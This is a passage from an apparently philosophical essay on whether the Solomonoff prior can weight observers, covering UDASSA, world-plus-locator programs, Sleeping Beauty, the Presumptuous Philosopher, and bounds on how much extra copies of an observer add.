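Ebtekar and colleagues try to fill this gap by replacing simplicity with accessibility, an idea they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. A predictor then only has to do about as well as the accessible ones. It doesn't have to match one that has next year's sports results in its code, because nobody could have written that one. Ebtekar and colleagues measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. For someone with no books, the instruction for *Hamlet* has to contain the whole text, or a compressed version of it. Someone with an internet connection can fetch the play with one line of code, and someone who knows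 it by heart needs only the title.

One proposal formalises a reasoner's "information vantage point" as the reference machine together with a second input tape, q, which holds everything the reasoner already has, such as books, data, software and programming languages. The new prior, M_q(x), is the probability that the output begins with x when the program comes from fair coin tosses and the machine can consult q. A program can use any programming language on the tape by specifying its location, which takes only a few bits. More material does not always help, though. Borges's Library of Babel contains every possible 410-page book, but directions to a particular book would generally be as long as the book itself.

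Now consider a rival predictor with code p. Let M_pq be the prior of a reasoner who can consult both p and q. The information that p contains about the data x, beyond what q already provides, is

I_q(p : x) = log₂ ( M_pq(x) / M_q(x) )

This is the number of bits by which access to the rival's code would have reduced the reasoner's loss. By Theorem 3 of Ebtekar and colleagues, for any data x,

regret of M_q against the rival ≤ I_q(p : x) + c

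where c depends only on the reference machine. The proof takes two steps. With p on the tape, a random program has some fixed chance of simply running it, so M_pq(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gave to x. One can therefore put M_pq(x) in place of the rival's probability in the formula for regret, at the cost of a constant, and this leaves the definition of I_q(p : x).

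The older bound grew with the full length of the rival's code. If that code includes a million random digits unrelated to the data, the older bound allows a regret of a million bits, while the new one allows hardly more than the constant. A rival with tomorrow's data in its code can still predict much better, but a companion theorem limits anyone's chances of producing such a rival. If a reasoner generates p from q using r bits of new instructions and any number of coin tosses, p will on average contain at most r bits of further information about the data, plus a constant. The chance of exceeding that limit by 20 bits is less than one in a million.

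This distinguishes the two functions on 19 points. A short program can identify f₁ from f(4) = 4 alone, but a program that identified f₂ from fewer than all three observations would have to contain about as much information as the observations themselves.

This is a better reason for the weights than an appeal to simplicity, but it changes the proposed default from Solomonoff's prior, which was meant for someone who knows nothing, to M_q, which is for someone who already has q. People with different libraries should then start from different priors. For example, if q happened to contain f₂ under a short label, a short program could select f₂ as easily as f₁.

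The theorem also compares predictors only with one another. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure M_q will predict accurately. A bound on its distance from the truth would depend on how complex the world is from the reasoner's vantage point, and that complexity may well be high. Like the convergence theorem, this theorem does not help choose between two cosmologies that predict the same observations.

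A reasoner can either store past observations on the tape or treat them as the beginning of the data, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the choice affects its predictions. If the past is a run of zeros treated as data, the probability that a 1 comes next tends to zero as the run grows. If the zeros are on the tape, that probability never falls below some fixed positive number, because M_q is then compared with predictors whose record starts only at the next bit. Storing the past on the tape gives the reasoner a separate guarantee for each new episode, but it multiplies the bound on total regret by the number of episodes. Having observations available on the tape is therefore different from having learned from them, and a reasoner who adopts M_q still has to decide which observations to store there and which to treat as data.

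### Nothing better on offer

Some advocates rely partly on the lack of alternatives. In *Summary of UDASSA*, the programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney writes that the Solomonoff prior is "often considered the default probability distribution when no information is available". He thinks it is perhaps the only natural choice for a distribution over patterns of information, and cites its dominance. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that a reasoner who has not yet observed anything has no experience from which to form a subjective prior, and so needs an objective one. They also argue that the principle of indifference cannot provide one for an infinite list of hypotheses.

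Finney is right about the custom, at least among people who work on these questions. But a custom is weak evidence, and "the only natural choice" is hard to defend. Ebtekar and colleagues mention several other constructions that dominate every computable predictor and could also count as universal induction. They use Solomonoff's because the others seem to have similar properties and his is the original. Each choice of reference machine gives another candidate. Subjectivists would deny that anyone needs a default.

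Sterkenburg instead takes the lack of alternatives to show that there is no universal method of prediction. Ideally, such a method would learn every computable pattern and also be computable itself, but no method can do both. He thinks people should think hard about the biases of the methods they actually use.

This is good advice for someone who has a subject matter to think about and a record of past predictions to consult, but it is less useful to someone who wonders which of infinitely many places they occupy. They cannot give every place equal weight, and they have no record of earlier guesses about where they are. Finney's summary handles this case by applying the prior directly to observer-moments.

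## Adding the observer's position to the description

A prior over observations has to account for the observer's position, because every observation belongs to a particular observer. Suppose that in some world Bob sees red and Sally sees blue. Someone who knows every fact about that world, but not whether they are Bob or Sally, can't predict which colour they will see. For the same reason, a program that only simulates this world doesn't output anyone's observations. To print "red", it also has to find Bob in the simulation and copy what he sees onto the output tape.

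Such a program has two parts. The first generates a world, and the second, the locator, picks out one observer's data from it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the locator a "claw" that reaches into the simulated world. If the world part has |w| bits and the locator has |ℓ| bits, the weight of the whole program is

2^(−(|w| + |ℓ|)) = 2^(−|w|) × 2^(−|ℓ|)

Up to rescaling, these are the two factors that a prior over centred worlds requires, P(world) and P(position | world).

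For example, suppose that a 100-bit program generates a world with 1,024 observers and a 105-bit program generates a world with four. Within each world, all observers are equally easy to describe, and exactly one has the reasoner's data. Singling out one observer in 1,024 takes 10 bits and singling out one in four takes 2, so the totals are 110 and 107 bits. The second world gets eight times the weight of the first, although its program is longer. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives the same answer. The prior odds are 32 to 1 for the first world and the likelihoods are 1/1024 and 1/4, so the posterior odds are 8 to 1 for the second.

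Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, proposes that physicists judge theories of everything by the combined length of two programs. The first, q, represents the theory and outputs the whole history of the universe as one long string. The second, s, reads that string and extracts what a particular observer perceives. Among the pairs that reproduce the observer's data so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s). If a theory involves chance, he adds −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the data to this total. The Solomonoff prior sums over all such pairs instead of choosing one.

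Hutter applies the rule to the astronomical tables available in 1600. An Earth-centred model describes the sky almost as an astronomer sees it, so s can be simple. A Sun-centred model needs extra code to convert orbits into positions in Earth's sky. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if it saved more bits on the orbits than the conversion added. In fact, the Sun-centred model is also more accurate, and the Earth-centred model needs extra bits for a list of corrections.

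### Theories in which everything happens

A theory can have a very short first part and still be useless. Hutter's extreme example is a short program that writes the whole numbers in binary, one after another (110111001011…). Every finite string of bits appears somewhere in this sequence. If a finite string can encode the history of the universe, the program will eventually produce it, along with every other possible history.

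An observer can't predict anything from this theory without knowing their position in the sequence. A history u that begins with a 1 is the u-th number in the sequence, so its position is u itself. Specifying that position therefore takes as many bits as the theory appeared to save.

Borges's Library of Babel works in the same way. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters per line drawn from 25 symbols, so there are 25^1,312,000 books. A short program could print them all in alphabetical order, but a typical book's number in that order takes about 6.1 million bits to write, as many as the book itself. A book in English has regularities that make it easier to compress, but its number can be compressed only as much as the book can.

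The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universe*, compared the collection of all universes to such a library and noted that neither takes any information to construct. This leaves open which universe we should expect to see. Moravec answered that we are most likely to be in universes that take the least initial information to explain us.

Hutter also considers a less extreme theory on which every computable universe exists. One program can generate them all by running every program a little at a time. To make predictions, an observer must also specify which universe they inhabit, and the shortest way to do that is to give the program q that generates it. The total length is Length(q) + Length(s) plus a constant for the code that runs every program. Any ordinary physical theory thus has a counterpart inside this multiverse that makes the same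 predictions and is only slightly longer, but physicists still have to find q.

### The length of an ordinary address

The length of a locator grows with the logarithm of the number of places, so the prior pushes people only modestly towards believing in small worlds. Singling out one of 10²² equally described stars takes log₂ 10²², or about 73 bits. Hutter allows for stars that have already died and gets 75 bits for the Sun. He adds 3 bits for Earth among eight planets and 33 for one person among seven billion, for a total of 111 bits.

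Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics together with gravity would fill about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth as long. Even then, adding the observer's address would lengthen it by less than one per cent. Hutter thinks this justifies theories that put us at a random place in a vast universe. When astronomers placed the Earth in an ordinary orbit in their descriptions, instead of at the centre of the world, the observer's address became a little longer, but the description of the planets' motions became much simpler.

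The locator also needs code, not counted in the 111 bits, for recognising stars, planets and people in a simulation that may represent only particles, and for turning what happens in someone's nervous system into data. Hal Finney, the programmer whose summary of UDASSA appeared earlier, estimated that locating a brain-sized region of the visible universe would take about 300 bits and that the whole locator would take under 1,000.

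Finney's estimate leaves out the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly splits into branches. He feared that a locator would then also have to specify a branch, and that this could take more bits than writing out the observer-moment directly. He would be right if the locator had to record every split, but programs that differ only in events that left no trace in the observer's data all print the same data. If there are 2^k such programs, each k bits longer because of those events, their combined weight equals that of one program without the extra k bits. Only events that left traces reduce the combined weight. A direct description of the observer-moment has to include those traces too, although nobody has shown that it would need the same number of bits for them.

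### UDASSA

The idea of weighting observers by the length of their descriptions came out of an internet mailing list. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (1998) invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist, and suggested three papers as a starting point. One was by Bostrom, on the doomsday argument. In the other two, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that every computable universe exists, and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that every mathematical structure does. In *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, from the same day, Dai called these two proposals similar and complementary, though neither author had cited the other.

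That June, Dai's *possibilities for I and Q* (1998) listed several ways to assign probabilities to "observer-instants", his term for observer-moments. Two of them begin with a prior over worlds. One gives each observer-instant the full weight of its world, which resembles SIA, and the other divides the world's weight equally among its observer-instants, which resembles SSA. Dai rejected the first because simple programs that just count eventually produce encodings of enormous numbers of observers, and so would dominate it. Both methods are undefined for a world with infinitely many observer-instants.

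Dai's other options avoid the two-stage procedure. One encodes each observer-instant as a string of bits and applies the Solomonoff prior to that string. Another starts from the random inputs that produce such strings, and gives the same probabilities for what one is observing now. Dai remarked that these options depend less on how one defines an observer. He didn't settle on one in that message, but the option of applying the prior to the string became the core of UDASSA.

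In *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, Finney (1999) explained Dai's proposal to count the information needed to locate a mind as well as the information needed to create it. The proposal addresses a problem raised by the counting program, which is very short and eventually produces a pattern identical to any given mind. If only the program's length counted, one might conclude that we are probably among its products. Finney applied Dai's proposal to a vat of water. One could select a subset of the water's countless molecular collisions that matched the firing of his neurons, but the selecting program would have to be about as elaborate as a simulation of his brain. The vat would therefore contribute almost nothing to the probability of his experience.

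Finney was uneasy that Dai's rule gives a mind less weight when there is noise around it, since thinking seems to be internal. He accepted this because anyone who already gives more weight to minds from short programs has no special reason to object. But he also noted that one could just as well penalise programs for long running times or large outputs, and that no single measure seemed uniquely right. This is a real weakness, because although Dai's rule keeps the counting program from dominating, other penalties might do so too.

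In July 2005, Finney's *UD + ASSA* set out the version that most later discussions cite, and *Summary of UDASSA* repeats much of it. "UD" stands for the universal distribution, another name for the Solomonoff prior. "ASSA" stands for the absolute self-selection assumption, under which people should regard their present observer-moment as randomly selected from all observer-moments. Each observer-moment's probability of being selected is proportional to its weight under the Solomonoff prior, so the selection is not uniform.

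The researcher Paul Christiano made the same proposal in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011). He describes the usual procedure as using simplicity to choose a universe and then a separate rule to count the observers in it. He instead applies a simplicity prior directly to experiences. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* suggests that Christiano reinvented the theory, since he seems to have credited Dai only after Dai commented on the post.

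By then Dai had abandoned the theory for updateless decision theory, in which an agent evaluates a whole policy by its results across possible worlds. *Against UD+ASSA, part 1* describes a case in which the ASSA makes someone 91% confident of being in one kind of universe. But if that person answers a question in line with this confidence, the people they leave behind are provided for in only a ninth as many universes as if they gave the other answer. Dai would give the other answer, because he cares about how many universes turn out well, not how probable his own observer-moment is. This is an objection to using the probabilities to make choices, and it doesn't show that another prior would be better for someone who only wants to know where they are.

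### The prior without the metaphysics

Early proponents of UDASSA also made large claims about what exists. Finney assumed that only "information objects" exist, and he counted integers, programs, universes and observers among them. Christiano suspected that the mere mathematical possibility of his thoughts was enough to make him conscious. Neither claim follows from the Solomonoff prior, and Carlsmith rightly complains that UDASSA's proponents tend to conflate the prior with the metaphysics.

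Someone who believes in exactly one physical world can use the same weights. The programs are then rival hypotheses about how that person's data arise, and the weights are degrees of confidence in those hypotheses. This person only has to assume that some computable process generates the data. Carlsmith suggests that the interesting part of UDASSA is what Solomonoff induction alone implies about observers. In *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin*, Finney (1999) had already made a similar point, calling Dai's approach promising but doubting that a theory of consciousness should depend on the existence of many universes.

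The metaphysics raises its own problem. Finney links weight to experience through the principle that you are more likely to be an information object with high measure, or weight. He admits that this seems to imply that you might be a table or the number 3, both of which have much shorter descriptions than a person. His solution is to consider only objects that resemble people in nature and complexity. A reasoner who treats the weights as credences about the source of their own data doesn't have this problem, because the number 3 isn't a hypothesis that predicts the data.

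Even if all computable universes exist, we still need weights to tell us how much to expect each continuation of a given history, because infinitely many of those universes contain someone with that history. Hutter tries to get the weights from what he calls the universal self-sampling assumption. He supposes that all computable universes exist and that we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program of up to L bits, and then lets L grow without limit. He concludes that we are most likely in the simplest universe consistent with what we have seen.

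This is Rathmanner and Hutter's argument that unread padding favours short programs, with actual universes in place of hypothetical programs. It adds a picture of what the probabilities refer to, but giving programs equal weight is still an assumption. Hutter says that no observation could refute this multiverse as long as our universe is computable. For the same reason, no observation could favour it over a single computable universe that looks the same.

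### Do the shortest programs contain a world?

The discussion so far has taken for granted that the shortest programs for a person's data simulate a world and extract an observer's experience from it. Carlsmith points out that this is an assumption, and that supporters of UDASSA have argued for it only briefly.

The usual argument is based on comparing description lengths. Finney guesses that an observer-moment contains at least gigabytes of information, whereas describing a universe like ours and a locator might take some thousands of bits. Similarly, a detailed picture of part of the Mandelbrot set, a shape generated by repeating one simple formula, can be described much more briefly by giving the formula and the coordinates than by listing the pixels.

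A commenter on Christiano's post argued that a simplicity prior should instead favour solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. The commenter reasoned that anyone who has a world and a pointer to an observer can work out the observer's mental state, so the pair must contain at least as much information as the state. Christiano replied that this misunderstands complexity, because a world with a pointer is one of the programs that produce the mental state, and he believed it was the shortest. A direct description of a brain, with no laws of physics to draw on, would be enormously longer.

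That answers the commenter's first objection, but the commenter then raised a better one. Many programs could produce the mental state besides a literal listing of it and our whole universe with a pointer. One could compress it in some other way, perhaps as part of a small artificial universe quite unlike ours. The commenter wondered whether all of quantum mechanics and general relativity was really implicit in the mental state of Socrates, or of a cow. Carlsmith also worries that people have compared the options that come to mind and ignored the other computable ones.

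How serious this is depends on the data. Describing the world adds a fixed length to a program, and the program makes up for it by predicting things that a smaller program would have to list separately. Random detail doesn't help, since every program has to list it. Hutter's observer has a record of a whole life, including books and experimental results, and it is hard to see how anything much simpler than physics could account for all of it. UDASSA assigns weights to single moments. A moment spent reading about particle physics may contain enough detail to offset the length of the laws, but a moment in a cow's life may not.

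Carlsmith considers two further arguments. The first is that the simplest explanation of our experience is that we are observers in an external world, so the shortest programs have that form. He is more confident that there is an external world than that it is the simplest explanation, and he doubts that our intuitive idea of simplicity matches program length on an arbitrary machine. The second is that we are in fact observers in a world, and Solomonoff induction converges on the truth. Carlsmith thinks this comes close to begging the question. It also requires more than the convergence theorem proves, since the theorem gives no reason to prefer a program with a world to one without if both print the same data forever.

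The first assumption is therefore plausible for a long and varied record, but much less so for a brief moment. Christiano himself told Carlsmith that he doesn't endorse it in any straightforward sense. Some later theories drop it and start from the observer's own state.

### Are the world and the locator separate?

Carlsmith's second assumption is that the world and the locator occupy separate stretches of the input tape. Without it, one can't hold the world fixed and compare observers by the lengths of their locators. He is less confident in this assumption than in the first. The shortest program might use the same bits for both parts, even though programmers would naturally write them separately.

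In his example, the locator points to the place whose coordinates appear in the code for the world. Suppose coordinates normally take 300 bits, and one place's coordinates happen to match the first 300 bits of the world's code. An instruction to reuse those bits might take only 20 bits, so that place would get 2²⁸⁰ times as much weight as its neighbours. The chance that anyone lives there is tiny, but the example shows that the length of a locator can depend on how the world's code is written.

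A standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, from the 1970s, limits the damage. For self-delimiting programs, and up to a constant that depends only on the reference machine,

K(w, ℓ) = K(w) + K(ℓ | w*)

Here K(w, ℓ) is the length of the shortest program that produces both the world's code and the locator, w* is the shortest program for the world's code, and K(ℓ | w*) is the length of the shortest program for the locator when the machine can consult w*. A program that produces the world's code first and then the locator is therefore at most a constant longer than the shortest program for both, as long as the second step can use w*.

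The theorem applies only when a program determines a definite world and a definite locator. It doesn't rule out a shorter program that merges simulation and extraction so that nobody could separate them. The constant also matters because each extra bit in a locator halves an observer's weight, even though a few bits are negligible next to the thousands that describe a universe. An unknown difference of ten bits is enough to reverse odds of 500 to 1 between two people in the same world.

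## Worlds with more copies of the observer

A world can contain several observers with exactly the same data. Programs that extract the data of different copies all print the same output, so the Solomonoff prior adds up the programs' weights. This seems to favour worlds with more copies of the observer, as SIA does, but whether it does in practice depends on how the locators work.

### Sleeping Beauty

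The standard test case is a thought experiment called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but she cannot tell which day it is when she wakes. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

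David Lewis answered 1/2, because that was Beauty's credence on Sunday and she always knew that she would wake up. Others, such as Adam Elga, answer 1/3. Neal supports 1/3 with a bet that Beauty can take at each awakening, which pays her $2 on tails and costs her $3 on heads. If her credence in heads is 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents and declines, but if it is 1/3, she expects to gain about 33 cents and accepts. Accepting makes money over many repetitions, because she wins twice whenever the coin lands tails.

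Neal also asks what happens if someone tells Beauty that it is Monday. Given heads, it was certain to be Monday, and given tails, the probability was 1/2, so a credence of 1/2 in heads would rise to 2/3. Neal finds it ridiculous that a well-rested person should assign probability 2/3 to heads on a fair coin flip merely because the result will determine whether she later loses a memory. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues that if Beauty dreams before she wakes, principles that Lewis's followers accept imply that her credence in heads should be below 1/2.

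The Solomonoff prior can give either answer. Suppose the programs for the heads world and the tails world are equally long, and each awakening has its own 10-bit locator. The heads world then contributes 2⁻¹⁰ and the tails world 2 × 2⁻¹⁰, so the probability of heads is 1/3, as under SIA.

Now suppose the locator is a 10-bit instruction to pick one of Beauty's awakenings at random. The heads world has only one awakening, which takes 10 bits and contributes 2⁻¹⁰. In the tails world the machine has to read one more random bit to choose the day, so each awakening takes 11 bits, and the two together contribute 2 × 2⁻¹¹ = 2⁻¹⁰. The two worlds therefore have equal weight and the probability of heads is 1/2, as under SSA with Beauty's awakenings as the reference class.

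The full prior includes both kinds of locator. If both are 10 bits long, the weights of heads and tails are in the ratio 2 to 3, so the probability of heads is 2/5. If the instruction to pick at random is three bits longer, its weight is an eighth as large and the probability of heads is about 0.35. Nobody knows which kind is shorter on a given reference machine. Carlsmith thinks 1/3 is the right answer, but he trusts the ordinary arguments for it more than any guess about locators.

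*Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty*, a forum post, tries to show that the prior gives heads a probability of 1/3. The post responds to an argument for 1/2, which is that "heads" is enough to identify an awakening but "tails" needs another bit to give the day, so each tails awakening should have half the weight of the heads awakening. The post replies that "Tuesday" is also enough, since Beauty wakes on Tuesday only after tails. Only the Monday awakening after tails needs two facts, and a program can state them in either order. The two resulting programs are each one bit longer, so together they weigh as much as one program without the extra bit, and all three awakenings have equal weight.

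This leaves out some programs. A program that specifies the day first can also identify the heads awakening as "Monday, heads", and one that specifies the coin first can identify the Tuesday awakening as "tails, Tuesday". If each fact takes one bit, the heads awakening has weight 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, the Tuesday awakening also has 3/4, and the Monday awakening after tails has 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. These weights sum to 2, so the probability of heads is (3/4)/2 = 3/8. This is the average of the 1/2 given by coin-first programs and the 1/4 given by day-first programs.

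### The most that copies can add

Although the exact answer depends on the locators, there is a limit on how much extra copies can matter. Take a world whose program has |w| bits, and consider all the locators that extract the observer's data from it. The weight of this world, given the data, is

2^(−|w|) × Σ 2^(−|ℓ|), summed over those locators

No locator is the beginning of another, so the sum is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. Suppose another world has an equally long program but only one such observer, whose locator has 40 bits. The sum for that world is at least 2⁻⁴⁰. A world full of copies can therefore have at most 2⁴⁰ (about 10¹²) times as much weight, even if it has infinitely many copies.

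The sum is the probability of the data given the world, so it cannot exceed 1. Dorr and Arntzenius make a parallel point against one defence of SIA, which says that a person is more likely to exist as an observer in a world with more observers. This defence produces SIA's verdicts in general only if the probability of being an observer grows in proportion to the number of observers, and no probability can do that without limit. They conclude that supporters of SIA would do better to build the bias towards large populations into their prior over worlds. The Solomonoff prior has no such bias, because a world's weight depends only on the length of its program.

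The limit is less restrictive than the example suggests, because forty bits is a very short locator. Finney estimated that it takes 300 bits to find a brain-sized region of the visible universe. If that is right, the limit is at least 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. This rules out an infinite preference for worlds with infinitely many copies but still allows an overwhelming one.

However, a world could reach the ceiling only if almost any random string worked as a locator for the observer's data. Much of a locator is code for recognising people and reading their experience, and more copies don't shorten that code. If 30 of the 40 bits are code of this kind, extra copies found with the same code can raise the world's weight by a factor of at most 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

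### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to SIA. Physicists are left with two equally plausible theories, one in which the universe contains a trillion trillion observers (10²⁴) and one in which it contains a trillion times as many (10³⁶). They are about to run a simple experiment that would decide between them when a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Neal notes that even if the experiment went against that theory, the philosopher would blame fraud, incompetence or bad luck, each of which has a probability greater than one in a trillion.

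Charlie Steiner discussed what Solomonoff induction implies here in two LessWrong posts, the first undecided and the second siding with the philosopher. In the first, he imagines a Solomonoff reasoner who asks how many bits it takes to specify which observer it is. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the observers are copies of one person. Writing the number k in binary takes about log₂ k bits, so copy number k has a weight of about 1/k. The total for n copies is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to the natural logarithm of n. A trillion copies would then have only about 28 times the weight of one copy, and the theory with 10³⁶ observers would be only about 1.5 times as likely as the theory with 10²⁴.

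Commenters disagreed with Steiner about how many bits it takes to specify a copy's number. The table compares the main possibilities, leaving out the code that all copies share.

| How the locator identifies a copy | Weight of copy k | Total for n copies |
|---|---|---|
| Binary number with no end marker | about 1/k | about ln n |
| Binary number with every digit doubled and an end marker | roughly proportional to 1/k² | less than twice the weight of copy 1 |
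| Number padded to log₂ n digits | 1/n | 1 |
| Coordinates in a region with N places | 1/N | n/N |

Steiner's calculation gives a logarithm because it leaves out the marker for where each locator ends. A total that grows like ln n eventually exceeds 1, but by Kraft's inequality the total for locators that mark their own end cannot. One commenter pointed out that the total converges with self-delimiting numbers, so extra copies add at most a constant factor. Steiner accepted that the calculation had left out some bits.

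Another commenter argued that copies bring no gain in total probability. Picking out one copy among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which makes each copy a trillion times less likely, and the number of copies exactly cancels this. If the number identifying a copy is padded to a fixed length, the program needs the total number of copies to determine where that number ends, but it may be able to compute the total from the simulated world.

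The post on Sleeping Beauty agrees with the philosopher. It suggests that each observer can be described in many ways, such as "the second" or "the one after the first", and that these descriptions together might restore the full SIA preference, though it acknowledges that this is unproven. Kraft's inequality shows that this can't work for an unlimited number of copies, because the total weight of all the descriptions, including the alternative ones, is at most 1.

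The post also appeals to intuition with an example. Someone has just pressed a button that, if a fair coin landed heads, killed all but a random trillion of the universe's 10³⁶ observers. A survivor should be almost certain that the coin landed tails, because the survivor existed before anyone pressed the button and had only a 10⁻²⁴ chance of surviving heads. But nobody in Bostrom's story has survived anything, and the dispute is about whether existing is similar evidence.

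### Density and size

With locators based on coordinates, the prior favours theories in which copies of the observer are common, but not theories that merely have more space. The total weight of n copies in a region with N places is n/N, the density of copies. Doubling the number of copies in the same region doubles the weight, as under SIA. If the region also doubles in size, each address is one bit longer, which halves each copy's weight and returns the total to its original value.

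Neal independently argues that these two cases differ. Suppose that Earth-like planets can form throughout the galaxy on one theory, but only in a narrow zone containing a fraction f of its stars on another. Nobody knows whether the Sun is in that zone. SIA multiplies the odds of the narrow-zone theory by f. Neal asks us to imagine that intelligent plasma beings live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. When those in the Sun discover people on Earth, they will also multiply the odds by f, because a given star is f times as likely to have an inhabited planet if the narrow-zone theory is true. They have the same evidence as we do, so it would be strange for us to disagree with them. Neal finds no comparable argument for theories that differ only in the size of the universe, and thinks that no clear conclusion follows in that case.

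The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the locators using coordinates, and it answers only part of Bostrom's objection. How easily intelligent life evolves affects the density of observers, and Dorr and Arntzenius objected to being confident about that before looking. A locator that lists the inhabited planets and picks one at random would remove the preference for denser worlds, but it would also give 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty.

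### A series of losing bets

In a second post, *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, Steiner argues that a Solomonoff reasoner would accept a series of bets that can only lose. A powerful being called Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to copy you. Specifying which copy you are takes an extra bit, so you assign probability 1/2 to being uncopied and 1/4 to being each copy. Omega offers two bets in chocolate bars, then, if there are two copies, shoots one without telling the other. Steiner argues that the survivor no longer needs the extra bit, so the odds of having been copied return to even. Omega then offers a third bet.

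| Deal | Uncopied person | Copy that Omega shoots | Surviving copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shooting | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Also before the shooting | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
| After the shooting | −2 | none | +2.1 |
| Total | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

Each deal looks profitable at the time, yet nobody gains overall and both copies lose.

The best reply in the comments is that the odds do not return to even. Finding yourself alive rules out being the copy that Omega shot, and Bayes' rule turns the remaining 1/2 and 1/4 into 2/3 and 1/3. At those odds you would lose 0.63 bars on average by taking the last deal, so you decline it. The survivor's locator does not get shorter either, because the dead copy is still part of the world's history. A locator could pick out the person who is alive after a certain time, but it would have to specify the time. Someone who starts with SIA's odds, 1/3 for each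 of the three possibilities, also avoids the loss, by declining the first deal.

The reply works if the data are an observer's whole history. It is less secure for UDASSA, which weights single observer-moments and, as Dai pointed out, has no rule for linking one moment to the next. If the shortest locator searches the world at the present moment for someone with given memories, it may find two people before the shooting and one afterwards. The odds could then shift as Steiner described.

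### Neal's alternative

Neal's own method, which conditions only on the existence of someone with one's exact memories, also favours populous worlds, but only up to a point. If each of n observers independently has a tiny probability ε of having those memories, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is close to nε while nε is small, so the method agrees with SIA, but it levels off at 1 once a duplicate is almost certain to exist. By Neal's rough estimate, there are about 10^(3×10¹⁰) possible sets of human memories, so the preference for larger universes can become enormous before it levels off. Beyond that point, experiments no longer provide evidence under this method. Dorr and Arntzenius imagine a measurement that yields 34.31 in 1 trial out of 20 on one theory and in 1 out of 1,000 on another. Getting that result should favour the first theory by 50 to 1, but if both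 theories predict enough observers, someone with your memories almost certainly gets it on either. Neal proposes ignoring the possibility of such large universes, which Dorr and Arntzenius call patently unreasonable. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* likewise finds that the method works well in small finite cases but runs into problems in a sufficiently large multiverse. Experiments still provide evidence under the Solomonoff prior in such a universe, because a program has to locate one particular observer, and a random choice among the experimenters produces 34.31 fifty times as often on the first theory.

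### Splitting a computer

The number of copies isn't always clear. Christiano imagines a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of a person. Splitting it would give two computers, each one atom thick, that run the same simulation independently. If this creates a second person, it is unclear when, because the two layers might already have been able to run separately while they were touching, or might keep synchronising after they part.

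Christiano argues that under UDASSA, nobody has to say when one person became two. If it takes 300 bits to point to one layer, the thick computer's two layers give two 300-bit descriptions of the person's experience, with a total weight of 2 × 2⁻³⁰⁰. After the split there are still two descriptions of the same length, so the total weight doesn't change.

The drawback is that a person on a thick computer has twice the weight of the same person on a thin one. Dai asked Christiano to imagine learning that he lives on a two-atom computer, whose owner offers either to move him to a one-atom computer or to toss a coin and shut the simulation down on heads. Each option halves his expected weight, and Dai asked whether he would really be indifferent between them. Carlsmith adds that simulated people should apparently pay a great deal for thicker wires, although they could not detect the difference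 by introspection. He also thinks Christiano's original problem is less serious than it looks, since philosophers already accept that many things that matter have vague boundaries.

Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument assumes a particular kind of locator. A thicker computer contains more targets if locators point to arrangements of atoms, but it may contain only one if they point to computers or to patterns of cause and effect. He sees no reason to think that locators for atoms are the shortest.

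A commenter on Christiano's argument described an alternative locator, which gives the computer's coordinates at some early time and then follows the computer as a single object. Making the computer thinner hardly changes this locator, so the person inside keeps almost all their weight, and doubling the thickness of the wires no longer doubles that weight. If the computer splits, the locator needs one more bit to specify which half to follow. Each half then has half the original weight, so splitting still leaves the total unchanged. But two thin computers that came from one thick computer now have, together, only half the weight of two identical ones that someone built separately.

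## Unequal weights for identical observers, and infinite worlds

Two people in the same world can have exactly the same experiences and still get different probabilities under the Solomonoff prior. The program for the world is the same for both, so the one with the shorter locator gets more weight. Since they see the same things, no observation can correct the difference.

Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism". He pictures God throwing souls into a world where some bodies attract them more strongly than others, just because those bodies are easier to locate. SSA and SIA both give these people equal probabilities.

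### Numbered rooms

In Carlsmith's main example, each room in a long row contains a copy of the same man, and none of the men knows his room number. The reference machine differs slightly from the one described earlier. Its input has three symbols, 0, 1 and X, each chosen by a fair three-sided coin, so each extra symbol divides a program's weight by 3 instead of 2. The machine stops reading at the first X. Every locator consists of the same code for finding a numbered room, followed by the room number in binary and an X, so the rooms' weights differ only because some numbers have more digits.

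| Rooms | Binary digits | Weight of each room | Total for these rooms | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2–3 | 2 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 1/27 | 4/27 | 19/27 |
| 8–15 | 4 | 1/81 | 8/81 | 65/81 |

These weights leave out the code that all the locators share. Each group of rooms has two-thirds of the total weight of the group before it, and 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … adds up to 1, so the weights for an infinite row of rooms are already probabilities. Room 10, which is 1010 in binary, has a probability of 1/81, or 1/27 of room 1's.

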